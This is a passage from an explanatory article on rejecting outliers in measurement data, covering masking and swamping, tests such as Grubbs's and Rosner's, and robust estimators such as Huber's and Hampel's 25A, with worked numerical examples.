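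A 2% premium requires a cut-off of 1.154638, just short of the maximum. Anscombe translated this into a rule about distances, which deletes the highest or lowest reading if it is more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other is. If two readings are 10.0 and 10.1, the rule keeps a third reading of 18.0. If the first two are both 10.0, it deletes a third reading of 10.1, because 0.1 is more than 82 times zero.

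When one of the three readings has an error of 79 standard deviations, the rule detects it only about half the time. The error has to be three or four times larger before the rule is virtually certain to detect it. Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd", and Guttman and Smith repeated his judgment nine years later.

Three readings are enough for a rejection rule to give useful protection if the analyst knows the spread. A rule with a 1% premium then removes 79% of the mean squared error when one reading is wrong by six standard deviations. Anscombe guessed that rules based on an estimated spread would detect little unless the estimate had about 30 degrees of freedom, or independent pieces of information. A set of three readings supplies two, so a laboratory could reach 30 by pooling fifteen earlier sets of three made with the same method.

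Some chemists use a simpler method, which *On the conditional distribution of the mean of the two closest* (2019) calls "best of three". They take three measurements and average the two closest together. This is a rejection rule with a cut-off of zero, since it always deletes the most distant reading. If all three readings are good and their errors follow a bell curve, the result has 0.64 of the variance of a single reading, compared with 0.33 for the mean of all three, which is a premium of 91%. Taking only two readings and averaging them would give a lower variance, 0.50.

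### A Latin square with three suspects

In a set of repeated readings, a gross error mostly affects the residual of the reading that contains it. In a designed experiment, the analyst estimates several effects at once, and the error spreads across the estimates. Anscombe illustrated this with a Latin square, a layout in which each treatment occurs once in every row and once in every column. Here are his nine yields, with the treatments labelled A, B and C. The standard deviation of ordinary errors is 1.

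| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A: 13.9 | B: 5.9 | C: 6.3 |
| Row 2 | C: 6.0 | A: 5.7 | B: 6.4 |
| Row 3 | B: 6.0 | C: 6.3 | A: 4.9 |

The 13.9 looks wrong at a glance, but the residuals do not single it out. Once the analyst has allowed for rows, columns and treatments, the 13.9, the 6.4 and the 6.3 in row 3 all have the same residual, 2.04. Good data would give residuals with a standard deviation of 0.47. Lowering any one of the three readings by 9.2 makes all nine residuals satisfactorily small, but the choice decides what the experiment finds:

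| Reading replaced | New value | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 6.4 | −2.8 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 6.3 (row 3) | −2.9 | 8.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 |

Treatment A has the lowest mean in the first row of this table and the highest in the other two. An impartial rule, which uses no prior knowledge about the effects under study, gives no basis for preferring any of the three readings. Deleting all three leaves too few readings to estimate the effects.

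The experimenter can do better. Anscombe noted that rejecting the 6.4 or the 6.3 implies a negative yield, that small effects are usually more plausible than large ones, and that someone may have written 13.9 instead of 3.9. The first reason is stronger than the second, because a negative yield is impossible whatever the treatments do, while the belief that their effects are small is an opinion about what the experiment should measure.

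Other designs have a milder form of the problem. When an analyst estimates 80 quantities from 100 readings, a rule with a 2% premium protects well only against errors of about 12.8 standard deviations, instead of 5.1. Anscombe observed that in a more ingenious design, a gross error can spoil more of the estimates and is harder to see.

### Where the assumptions fail

Anscombe assumed that whatever spoils one reading does not affect its neighbours, and conceded that this might not hold in practice. The assumption fails in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's example, where one wrong instrument setting spoiled four readings, three of which lay among the good values. Ordinary errors can also depend on one another. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, urged statisticians to look beyond outliers and long tails to problems such as serial dependence, the tendency of successive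 errors to resemble each other. If each error has a correlation of 0.2 with the next, and the correlation dies away geometrically, the variance of the mean of a long series is 50% higher than the usual formula gives, which makes a premium of 1% or 2% negligible by comparison.

He also assumed that gross errors are unrelated to the true values. A balance that sticks only under heavy loads violates this assumption. Deleting its bad readings removes mostly readings of heavy objects, so the average of the rest is too low even if every deletion was correct.

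The premiums also depend on the assumption of a bell curve, but departures from it do not always increase them. Under Laplace's longer-tailed law, a cut-off of 3.14 standard deviations deletes about 1.2% of good readings, seven times as many as under the bell curve. Yet in a large sample, deleting them lowers the variance of the estimate by about 7%, because they were adding more noise than information. The rejection rate alone would wrongly suggest that the rule performs much worse under Laplace's law.

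That benefit depends on the data being distributed symmetrically. Waiting times, for example, often include many short values and a few long ones. If they follow an exponential distribution and the analyst deletes everything more than 3.14 standard deviations above the mean, the average of the remaining times is about 6.7% too low. Collecting more data does not shrink this bias, and with 1,000 readings it is already about twice the standard deviation of the mean.

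Finally, the argument covers only the estimation of means and similar quantities. Anscombe explicitly excluded observations made mainly to measure spread. The Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry (1989), in *Robust Statistics*, considered rejection plainly wrong when the purpose is to assess variability. The problem is clearest with rare events. An engineer who deletes every load more than four standard deviations above the average will conclude that such loads never occur.

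### Discarding a value and forgetting it

Anscombe thought people could reasonably disagree about how far an analyst may forget a rejected reading, but not about whether rejection is ever allowed. His own rule lets the analyst forget a known blunder but not a real extreme value. Under an insurance rule, the analyst usually deletes a reading without learning which of these it was. It may have been a real value, so the analyst should report it.

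On reporting, Anscombe referred readers to William Kruskal's "Some remarks on wild observations", just published in the same journal. Kruskal wanted analysts to report apparently wild observations whether or not they kept them in the analysis, even when they believed they knew the cause. This is stricter than Anscombe's rule and guards against analysts who too easily decide that a reading was a blunder. The National Bureau of Standards, the American measurement laboratory, later reprinted Kruskal's remarks for other standards laboratories in *Precision Measurement and Calibration* (1969).

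A record of deletions also helps a laboratory estimate how often gross errors occur, which corresponds to how often fires happen in the householder's case. A laboratory that applies the 2% rule to 10,000 good readings should expect to delete about 17. If it deletes 60 out of 10,000 actual readings, either gross errors are occurring or the ordinary errors have longer tails than the bell curve, and the laboratory can check the deleted readings to find out which.

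## How outliers hide one another: masking and swamping

Guttman and Smith put one bad reading in each of their simulated samples. Real samples can contain several, and a second bad reading can stop a rule from finding either one.

Among the original ten readings, the 14.0 lies 2.81 standard deviations from the mean. Grubbs's test, a common way to judge such a figure, compares the largest distance in the sample with a critical value. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* gives the formula. For ten readings and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the critical value is about 2.29, so the test rejects the 14.0.

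Now replace the 10.4 with a second bad reading, 14.2:

9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 14.0, 14.2

The mean rises to 10.78 and the standard deviation to 1.76. The 14.2 is only 1.95 standard deviations from the mean and the 14.0 is 1.83, so Grubbs's test rejects neither. Chauvenet's rule, with its limit of 1.96, also keeps both. The median is still 10.0 and the scaled MAD still 0.22, so the 14.2 is about 19 scaled MADs from the median and the 14.0 about 18.

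This is also masking, but here two outliers hide each other. Each pulls the mean towards the other and inflates the standard deviation used to judge both.

Masking also affects tests that don't use the standard deviation. For ten readings, Dixon's test divides the gap between the two highest by the distance from the highest to the second lowest. With the 14.0 alone, the ratio is 0.86, well above the critical value of 0.478. With both the 14.0 and the 14.2, it is 0.05. The American standards body ASTM gives a milder example in its *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* (2016), using ten breaking strengths of copper wire. The highest is 596 pounds and the next is 584. Grubbs's test rejects the 596, but Dixon's test narrowly keeps it, with a ratio of 0.462. If the 584 had been 578, the ratio would have been 0.69 and Dixon's test would have rejected the 596 too.

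### A ceiling on every standardised distance

When the analyst computes the standard deviation from the same readings, no reading can lie more than a certain number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a suspect reading lies a distance *d* above the mean. Deviations from the mean add up to zero, so those of the other *n* − 1 readings add up to −*d*. Their squares have the smallest possible sum when each reading lies *d*/(*n* − 1) below the mean, and that sum is *d*²/(*n* − 1). With the suspect's own *d*², the total is at least *nd*²/(*n* − 1). Dividing by *n* − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation *s* of at least *d*√*n*/(*n* − 1), so

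*d*/*s* ≤ (*n* − 1)/√*n*

In a set of ten readings, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that rejects anything more than three standard deviations away can therefore never reject one of the ten, even if someone wrote 14 million instead of 14.0. That rule needs at least eleven readings before it can reject one, and Wright's limit of 3.37 needs at least fourteen. For three readings the maximum is 1.155, the figure that Guttman and Smith gave.

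In NIST's own example, seven measurements of a uranium isotope lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and an eighth is 245.57. The eighth is 2.469 standard deviations from the mean, just below the ceiling of 2.475 for eight readings, so multiplying it by a thousand would hardly change its score. The ten log incomes from the first section behave similarly. In Peter Rousseeuw's lecture slides, *Robust Statistics*, the income of about 4 million scores 2.8 by the usual method and 31 when measured from the median with a robust measure of spread.

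The critical value in Grubbs's test is the ceiling multiplied by a factor below one, so a single bad reading will always exceed it if it is far enough out. This is not guaranteed for two bad readings. If they are equal and lie on the same side of the rest, the same argument shows that neither can be more than √((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/(2*n*)) standard deviations from the mean. For ten readings this limit is 1.90, well below the critical value of 2.29, however large the two errors are.

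Pearson and Chandra Sekar worked out such limits in 1936 for a criterion that William Thompson had published the year before. They set it to reject, on average, one good observation in every ten samples. It then cannot reject more than one observation from a sample smaller than 11, more than two from a sample smaller than 22, or more than three from a sample smaller than 32. These limits assume the best case, in which all the other observations are identical and the outliers may lie on both sides of them. Their formulas imply that the criterion cannot reject either of two equal outliers on the same side unless the sample has at least 15 observations.

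They also drew five small samples with obvious outliers. The criterion found an outlier only in the sample that had just one. They still considered the criterion useful if the experimenter knew it might fail with more than one outlier.

Peirce's older criterion rejects both the 14.2 and the 14.0, because its limit falls from 1.878 standard deviations for one suspect value to 1.570 for two. But it also produces the high rate of false alarms that Anscombe criticised.

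### Good readings that look bad

Swamping is the opposite error, in which an outlier makes a good observation look like an outlier too. *Outliagnostics* (2019), which presents a method for displaying outliers in scatterplots, defines both effects by what happens when the analyst deletes an outlier. The deleted outlier was masking another observation if that observation then becomes an outlier, and swamping it if the observation stops being one.

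Suppose an analyst suspects the two highest of the original ten readings, 10.4 and 14.0, and tests them as a pair. A version of Grubbs's test adds up the squared distances from the mean for all ten readings, then does the same for the other eight using their own mean. It rejects both suspects if the second sum is a small enough fraction of the first. Here the sums are 14.76 and 0.18. Their ratio, 0.012, is below ASTM's critical value of 0.23, so the test rejects both readings. But if the analyst deletes only the 14.0 and then tests the 10.4 on its own, Grubbs's test does not reject it.

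A good reading can also keep a joint test from rejecting a bad one, as Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz (2006) point out in *Critical values for 22 discordancy test variants*. Suppose the three highest of the ten readings were 10.2, 10.2 and 10.7. Grubbs's test rejects the 10.7 when it is tested alone, because it lies 2.32 standard deviations from the mean. Testing it together with one of the 10.2s gives a ratio of 0.255. The test rejects the pair only if the ratio is below the critical value, and 0.255 is just above it, so the analyst keeps both.

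### Searching for several outliers

Testing the most extreme reading, deleting it if it fails, and repeating does not remove the 14.0 or the 14.2, because the most extreme reading passes the first test and the procedure stops. Pearson and Chandra Sekar had already warned that this procedure "may never get started".

Testing a block of suspected outliers together avoids this if the analyst knows how many there are. NIST's *Tietjen-Moore Test*, which describes a block test that allows outliers at either end of the sample, warns that specifying too few can cause masking and specifying too many can cause swamping. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) tried several tests, with block sizes from one to ten, on 2,000 simulated samples. Swamping was widespread even when there was only one large outlier, and masking was worse when the outliers lay close together.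 Pearson and Chandra Sekar wrote that a statistician who does not know what kind of outliers to expect is like a carpenter who must take a single tool to an unknown job.

Which outliers are removed can depend on whether they are tested one at a time or together. In the fifteen measurements of Venus from Chauvenet's worked example, the two most extreme residuals are −1.40 and 1.01. ASTM first tests them one at a time, which removes −1.40 and keeps 1.01, and then tests them as a pair, which removes both. Both tests use the 5% level, and it is not possible to tell from the data which result is right.

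Rosner's generalised test needs only an upper limit on the number of outliers. The analyst removes the most extreme reading, recalculates, removes the next and continues up to the limit, even if some distances don't exceed their critical values. The number of outliers is the number of the last step at which the distance exceeds its critical value. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* applies the test to 54 values. The first distance is 3.118 against a critical value of 3.158, so a one-at-a-time search would stop there. The second also falls short, but the third is 3.179 against 3.143, so the result is three outliers. NIST describes the critical values as reasonably accurate only for samples of about 15 or more readings.

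*Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) recommends another approach, the forward search, which starts with observations that are almost certainly good and works outwards. The analyst fits a model to a small central subset, measures every observation's distance from that fit, refits using a slightly larger subset of the nearest observations, and repeats this as the subset grows. A sudden jump in the distance of the nearest observation still outside the subset suggests that only outliers remain.

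In the altered set of ten readings, when the subset contains seven, the nearest reading outside it is about 2.1 of the subset's standard deviations from its mean. When the subset contains eight, the nearest reading outside it is 14.0, which is 25 standard deviations away. The ordinary limits don't apply to these figures, because a subset chosen for closeness has too small a spread. The test Cerioli and colleagues describe corrects for this.

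The analyst can also test all the readings at once by measuring their distances from a robust centre, such as the median, in units of a robust spread, such as the MAD. The table compares these methods at the 5% level, with a cut-off of 3.5 scaled MADs for the last one. The outward search needs no precise calculation here because the jumps are so large.

| Method | Rejects when only 14.0 is bad | Rejects when 14.0 and 14.2 are bad |
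|---|---|---|
| Grubbs's test, one at a time | 14.0 | Nothing |
| Test of the two highest together | 14.0 and 10.4 | 14.0 and 14.2 |
| Rosner's test, up to two outliers | 14.0 | 14.0 and 14.2 |
| Working outwards from a core | 14.0 | 14.0 and 14.2 |
| Distance from the median in MADs | 14.0 | 14.0 and 14.2 |

The last three methods all give the right answer, but robust distances can also produce false alarms. If an analyst rounds the original ten readings to the nearest half, they become one 9.5, seven 10.0s, one 10.5 and one 14.0. More than half the readings now equal the median, so the MAD is zero. Any cut-off set as a multiple of the MAD is then also zero, and it rejects the 9.5 and the 10.5 along with the 14.0.

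In larger data sets, the trouble comes from the number of tests. Cerioli and colleagues use "swamping" for any tendency to label good observations as outliers. They note that analysts often test each observation separately at the 2.5% level, which gives a roughly 92% chance of flagging at least one of 100 good observations. In their example, European trade data, outliers may point to fraud. Investigators face hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets, so a method that flags 2.5% of honest ones would produce more false leads than they could follow.

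### Several variables at once

An observation with several measurements can be an outlier without being extreme on any one of them. Suppose that height and arm span have a correlation of 0.95 in a group of adults, and that one person is 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below in arm span. About 13% of people are at least that far from average on each measure, so neither value is unusual by itself, but the combination would be extremely rare because tall people in this group almost always have long arms.

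The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two standardised variables *x* and *y* with correlation *r*, it is the square root of

(*x*² − 2*rxy* + *y*²)/(1 − *r*²)

For this person, the distance is 9.5. For someone 1.5 standard deviations above average on both measures, it is only 1.5.

In practice, the analyst estimates the means, spreads and correlations from the data, so outliers can distort all of them. Samuel Wilks's 1963 formula, which Cerioli and colleagues reproduce, implies that this distance also cannot exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*, however many variables there are. But the usual cut-off rises with the number of variables. For nine variables it is 4.36, which no observation can exceed in a sample of 20 or fewer.

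Large samples do not prevent masking either. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes nine measurements on each of 677 metal television parts from a new Philips production line. The ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed a few isolated outliers. Robust distances, based on the centre and spread of the most tightly grouped subset of parts, revealed a strongly deviating group between parts 491 and 565 and a marked change after the first 100 parts. Philips's engineers then investigated both.

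Finding such a group can lead to a good reason for deleting it. In another of their examples, from Shell's polymer laboratory, robust methods picked out several unusual pieces of foam among 217. The scientists who had measured the foam discovered that some of these pieces were made with a different production technique, and the analysts removed those. They found no explanation for another outlier, number 110, which may have been a large measurement error.

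### The giants of CYG OB1

Data from a star cluster in the constellation Cygnus show why masking matters and why uncovering the masked points may not settle what to do with them. The robustbase documentation page *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1* describes the data, which give the logarithms of surface temperature and light output for 47 stars. Forty-three belong to the main sequence, the band in which hotter stars are generally brighter. The other four are cool but very bright giants.

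A least-squares line through all 47 stars has a slope of −0.41, which implies that a star twice as hot as another gives off about 25% less light. Removing the four giants reverses the relationship. The slope becomes 2.05, which implies that the hotter star gives off about four times as much light.

The four giants do not stand out in the residuals from the first line. They all lie within 1.7 residual standard deviations of it because they have pulled the line towards themselves. The largest residual, at nearly 2 standard deviations, belongs to a main-sequence star, so an analyst who deleted the worst-fitting star would remove a good observation first. The giants lie between 6.5 and 7.9 standard deviations from the line fitted to the other 43 stars. Hubert and colleagues observe that many people find this effect hard to believe because they expect outliers to stick out from the fitted model.

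Deleting one star at a time does not reveal how much influence the giants have together. Removing the brightest giant changes the slope only from −0.41 to −0.17, because the other three keep it negative. Removing all four changes it ten times as much. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reports that masking can cause methods to fail when they search for the small set of observations whose removal would change a result the most. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) finds that procedures which leave out one observation at a time are also unreliable when the data contain several influential points.

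The giants are real stars, plotted correctly. An astronomer estimating the relation between temperature and light on the main sequence can leave them out of the fit and report the omission, because they belong to another population, like the visitor among Anscombe's staff. If the aim is to estimate the total light output of all 47 stars, the astronomer has to keep the giants, because they supply about 41% of it.

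An astronomer who wants only the main sequence must still decide whether to keep star 7, the coolest of the 43 stars that the documentation places there. Removing it raises the slope from 2.05 to 2.80, and it lies 3.4 standard deviations from the line through the remaining 42. Its temperature and brightness alone are not enough to tell whether it belongs to the main sequence.

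## Giving outliers less weight instead of deleting them

An analyst who uses a rejection rule decides whether to keep an outlier, then calculates as if that decision were certain. Robust estimators seem to make the decision unnecessary, because a small share of bad observations can move them only a little. In *Robust Statistics: How Not to Reject Outliers*, the Analytical Methods Committee recommended that chemists use these estimators, keeping every reading and giving the outlying ones less weight.

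The Committee's example is a set of 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour, in micrograms per gram. Twenty-two lie between 2.2 and 3.77, and the other two are 5.28 and 28.95. The 28.95 may be 2.895 with a misplaced decimal point. The usual tests reject both high values, leaving a mean of 3.11. If the 5.28 had been 4.77, the tests would have kept it, and this lower reading would have raised the mean to 3.19. The Committee's robust estimate is 3.21 either way, because every value above 4.22 has the same effect on it, so nobody has to decide whether 5.28 is an outlier.

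### Contamination too slight to notice

Much of the case for robust estimators goes back to a 1960 paper by the statistician John Tukey. Forty years earlier, the astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher had disagreed about how to measure spread. Eddington favoured the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. Fisher showed that if errors follow the bell curve exactly, the mean deviation needs 100 readings to match the precision that the standard deviation achieves with 88.

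Tukey supposed instead that a small share of the readings came from a second bell curve with the same centre and three times the spread. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives the result, using a figure that Peter Huber had corrected. If 0.18% of the readings come from the wider curve, the standard deviation is no longer more efficient than the mean deviation. At 1%, the mean deviation is about 1.4 times as efficient as the standard deviation, and at 5% it is about twice as efficient.

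An analyst would hardly notice 0.18% contamination. In 10,000 readings, that is 18 bad ones. About six of these lie more than three standard deviations from the centre, but so do some 27 good readings, so no rejection rule could pick out the six. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, quotes Tukey's conclusion that practical concern should focus on "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", since people will notice the gross kind anyway.

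Contamination reduces the efficiency of the mean less than that of the standard deviation. With 10% contamination, the mean's efficiency is about 70%, roughly the same as the median's. Leaving out the highest 6% and lowest 6% of readings keeps the mean's efficiency above about 95% at any contamination level up to 10%.

Real data are often worse than Tukey's example. Hampel collected reports of how often gross errors occur: in seismogram readings, 5% were certain and another 2% suspected; in a spot check of a clinic's records, 8 to 12%; and in industrial data, from under 1% to 20%. The industrial statistician Cuthbert Daniel could find nothing wrong in one set of about 3,000 values, but he thought it exceptional. Even careful measurements without obvious blunders tend to have somewhat longer tails than the bell curve.

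### Breakdown point and influence function

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad observations that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad reading can push the mean that far, so in large samples its breakdown point is zero. The median has a breakdown point of one half. If four of ten readings go to infinity, the median still lies among the other six, but if a fifth does, the median goes to infinity too. No reasonable estimator of the centre can do better, because a majority of bad readings could be mistaken for the good ones. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* notes that the MAD also has a breakdown point of one half, while the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles, has one of one quarter.

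The breakdown point describes the worst case. To describe the effect of one more reading at a given place, Hampel introduced the influence function:

IF(*x*) = lim (as *t* → 0) of [*T*((1 − *t*)*F* + *tδ*ₓ) − *T*(*F*)] / *t*

*F* is the distribution of the data, *T* is the estimator, and *δ*ₓ is a distribution with all its weight at *x*. The formula mixes a tiny share *t* of readings at *x* into the data and divides the resulting change in the estimate by *t*. For the mean, the result is the distance from *x* to the mean, which has no limit. For the median of a bell curve, it never exceeds 1.25 standard deviations. Adding one reading ten standard deviations from the mean to 1,000 good ones therefore moves the mean by about 0.01 standard deviations and the median by about 0.00125.

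The median is not very sensitive to outliers, but with good data that follow a bell curve its efficiency is only 64%, so it wastes more than a third of the readings. Most later estimators are attempts to get the same protection with less loss of efficiency.

### Huber's estimator on the ten readings

Huber's estimator, published in 1964, gives readings near the centre full weight, as the mean does, and limits the influence of the rest. The analyst needs a starting point, a measure of spread and a tuning constant. For the ten readings that end in 14.0, the starting point is the median, 10.0, and the measure of spread is the scaled MAD, 0.222. With the common tuning constant of 1.345, which makes the estimator 95% efficient for bell-curve data, the limit is 1.345 × 0.222, or 0.299.

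Every reading within 0.299 of the current estimate *m* has a weight of 1. Beyond that, the weight is the limit divided by the reading's distance:

*w* = min(1, 0.299 / |*x* − *m*|)

The analyst calculates the weighted mean, remeasures every distance from it, and repeats until the estimate settles. Starting from 10.0, the successive estimates are 10.023, 10.027 and 10.028. Seven readings end up with full weight. The 9.7 has a weight of 0.91, the 10.4 has 0.81 and the 14.0 has 0.075.

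The 14.0 still affects the estimate. Its weight multiplied by its distance is 0.299, the largest pull any reading can have, and a reading of 10.4 or 14 million would have the same pull. If the readings are measurements of a rod and the clerk wrote 14.0 for 10.4, the estimate is therefore 10.03 with or without the slip. The mean of the correct readings is 10.04, so an analyst who never discovers the slip loses almost nothing.

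Huber also proved that, for large samples, no estimator has a smaller worst-case variance than one of this form with its tuning constant matched to the share of bad readings. The proof assumes that this share is known, that the bad readings may come from any symmetric distribution, and that the rest follow a bell curve. Symmetry guarantees that the bad readings do not push the estimate to one side.

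The calculation depends on a sound measure of spread. The Committee tried it on the readings 2.9, 3.1 and 28.95. Huber's estimate is 3.22 when the spread is fixed in advance using the MAD. A version that estimates the centre and the spread together gives 11.65, the plain mean, because it treats all three readings as typical of a very imprecise method. *Robust Statistics* acknowledges that only other data can show whether 28.95 is an outlier or the method really is that imprecise.

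### Trimmed means and estimators that ignore distant values

To calculate a 10% trimmed mean, the analyst drops the top and bottom tenth of the readings and averages the rest. Here that removes the 9.7 and the 14.0 and gives 10.04. Trimming removes the same share of readings from every data set, however close together they are, so it can remove a reading that nobody suspected was wrong.

An extreme reading still affects the trimmed mean because it is trimmed in place of another reading at the same end. If the last reading had been 9.6 instead of 14.0, the analyst would have trimmed the 9.6 and the 10.4, and the result would have been 9.95. Tukey wanted a gentler method than trimming, so he proposed replacing each extreme value with the nearest remaining one. He called this Winsorizing, after his colleague Charlie Winsor. Huber recounts that trimming turned out to do what Tukey had wanted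 from Winsorizing, which was to reduce the influence of extreme values without ignoring them.

Hampel preferred estimators that ignore very distant values. One of them, 25A, caps a reading's pull once the reading is 2.5 unscaled MADs from the centre, reduces the pull beyond 4.5 and ends it at 9.5. For the ten readings, the pull ends 1.4 from the centre, so the 14.0 has no weight. Tukey's bisquare estimator works similarly, with weights that fall smoothly to zero.

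The table shows what happens to each estimate when the two highest of the ten readings change and the other eight stay the same.

| Estimator | Two highest: 10.4 and 10.4 | Two highest: 10.4 and 14.0 | Two highest: 14.0 and 14.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.04 | 10.40 | 10.78 |
| Median | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 10.04 | 10.04 | 10.49 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 10.02 | 10.02 | 10.02 |
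| Huber's estimator | 10.03 | 10.03 | 10.03 |
| Hampel's 25A | 10.04 | 10.00 | 9.95 |

The 10% trimmed mean has a breakdown point of 10%, so it can handle one bad reading in ten but not two. Huber's estimator can handle both cases, including the pair that Grubbs's test missed because each outlier masked the other. To two decimal places, 25A gives the same result as deleting the 14.0 and the 14.2 and averaging the remaining readings.

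### Are robust estimators more accurate than rejection?

In a 1985 study, Hampel treated "reject by some rule, then take the mean" as a single estimator and worked out its breakdown point under various rules. His later overview, also called *Robust Statistics*, reports that some rules cannot reject even one distant outlier among 20 observations, and that Grubbs's test can barely reject one among ten. The combination is workable with a better rule, but on high-quality data it typically loses at least 10 to 20% in efficiency compared with the better robust estimators.

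Hampel's figure of about 10 to 20% is far higher than the 1 or 2% loss in Anscombe's tables because the two measure different things. Anscombe compared the rule with the plain mean on data that follow the bell curve exactly. Hampel compared it with the best alternatives on data with slightly longer tails, where many readings are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. In a 1977 simulation, five statisticians rejected values by judgement, with similar losses of about 10 to 20%.

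Tukey's earlier simulations suggest why. Ordinary rejection rules did about as well as the best robust estimators when gross errors lay far from the other readings, but considerably worse when the distribution merely had somewhat more readings at moderate distances than the bell curve. A fixed cut-off gives full weight to a reading just inside it and none to one just outside.

Huber's estimator has no such cut-off, but it isn't the most accurate when outliers are distant, because they keep their maximum pull on the estimate. Hampel puts its avoidable loss in typical cases with outliers at 10 to 20% also. The estimators that avoid this loss give distant readings no weight. The evidence therefore supports gradually reducing the weight of doubtful readings and discarding those that are very far out.

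### Stigler's test on historical measurements

Most of this evidence came from theory or simulated data. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tried eleven estimators on twenty sets of real measurements of the sun's parallax (1761), the earth's density (1798) and the speed of light (around 1880). *Historical Data Sets* explains that such old experiments are useful because physicists now know these quantities very accurately, so we can see how far each estimate was from the truth.

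Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators. This was disappointing because supporters of those estimators had promised large gains.

The test is limited because it mixes random scatter with systematic error. Albert Michelson's hundred measurements of the speed of light in 1879 have a mean of about 299,852 kilometres per second and a median of 299,850. Both are more than 100 kilometres per second too high for the conditions in which he worked. Choosing between them matters very little when that error is fifty times the difference between them. An estimator can also score well by accident if its own error happens to offset the instrument's.

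Another criticism concerns the way Stigler prepared the data. According to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*, Stigler split the hundred measurements into five sets of twenty for convenience, and several later researchers assumed, contrary to Michelson's report, that Michelson had run five separate experiments. Michelson made no observations on some days and as many as ten on four days, and several conditions changed along the way. Shared errors can carry over from one set of twenty to the next, so the twenty data sets are not independent trials.

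Neither criticism justifies the stronger claims for robust estimators. Systematic error is common in real work, and giving outliers less weight does not correct an error that affects every reading. Tukey thought the choice among robust methods hardly mattered to users. Huber reports that Tukey advised routinely running both a classical and a robust method, and thinking hard only when their results differ enough to matter.

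### A different target quantity

A robust estimate can be precise and still measure the wrong quantity. If the ten readings are the factory's daily output, multiplying Huber's estimate of 10.03 by ten understates the ten-day total by nearly four tonnes, almost as much as using the median does. When the distribution is skewed, collecting more data does not close the gap between the robust estimate and the mean. For waiting times that follow an exponential distribution, the sample median converges to 69% of the mean.

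Hampel answered that analysts who use the mean often want a value that describes the bulk of the data, not the average of all the numbers in front of them, "however wrong they be". But he accepted that robust methods do not apply when the quantity itself varies greatly and the analyst needs its true average, as with incomes. In such cases he saw little alternative to using a suitable model and treating the largest values with great care.

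Hampel's own worked example, the differences in extra sleep that ten patients got from two drugs, falls between the two cases. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, while a dozen or so robust estimates all lie between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% trimmed mean runs from 0.87 to 1.79, about half the length of the interval for the mean. Hampel set the medical background aside and concluded that about 1.3 was the best estimate. That is sensible if the 4.6 is a faulty record. But if one patient in ten really gains 4.6 hours, the average benefit is larger than any of the robust estimates, and their narrow intervals give false confidence.

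The Committee stated explicitly that its estimates describe the mean of the "reliable" observations, which is a useful target for chemists measuring copper, provided that those observations form the majority. An analyst who chooses a robust estimator must therefore have already decided that extreme values should count for less. Deletion requires the same judgement about the target quantity, but with a robust estimator the analyst makes it for the whole data set at once.

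### Errors that all point the same way

According to *Robust Statistics*, gross errors in analytical chemistry almost always fall mainly on one side, so their effects do not cancel. Suppose 10% of a large set of readings are bad and all lie far above the rest, which follow a bell curve. The median is then 0.14 standard deviations too high, and Huber's estimate, with the constant 1.345, is about 0.18 too high. With 10,000 readings, either error is many times larger than the random uncertainty, and more data will not reduce the error.

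An estimator such as 25A avoids the problem here because it ignores readings that far away. But when the bad readings lie close to the good ones, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate. For example, one data set could have a true centre of 0 and 10% bad readings, mostly above it, while another has a true centre of 0.28 and 10% bad readings, mostly below it. The bad readings can be arranged so that both data sets have exactly the same distribution. Any method must then give the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.14 for at least one of them.

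The median's worst error is exactly 0.14, so it does as well as any method can against one-sided contamination of unknown form. To do better, the analyst needs information from outside the data, such as the fact that a particular fault can only produce values above 12.

### Whether a weight near zero is a deletion

With Huber's estimator, giving the 14.0 a weight of 0.075 is largely different from deleting it. If the analyst deletes it and keeps the same spread, the estimate falls from 10.03 to 9.99. The down-weighted reading still counts as evidence that the true value may be higher, but not as evidence of how much higher.

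Huber's estimate also changes smoothly. Under a rule that deletes anything more than 3.5 scaled MADs from the median, the limit for the ten readings is 10.78. An analyst would keep a last reading of 10.77 and report a mean of 10.08, but would delete a reading of 10.79 and report 10.00. Huber's estimate is 10.03 in both cases, so there is no reason to argue about which side of the limit the reading falls on.

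The sceptic is right about 25A and the bisquare. A reading beyond their outer limit has no effect. *Robust Statistics* describes these estimators as rejecting distant outliers "completely, but not suddenly". Hampel also wanted the computer program to list the outliers separately, as Kruskal required of analysts who delete them.

The analyst still chooses the estimator and its tuning constant. In the copper data the constant matters little, since values of 1, 1.5 and 2 give estimates of 3.23, 3.21 and 3.23. Where the choice matters more, a person who wants a particular result has more ways to get it. Hampel warned in 1973 that people who "lie with statistics" might welcome this freedom. The opinion piece *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup* recommends using a robust test from the outset, so that the choice of test doesn't depend on the data. An analyst who tries the robust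 method only after disliking the ordinary result loses that advantage.

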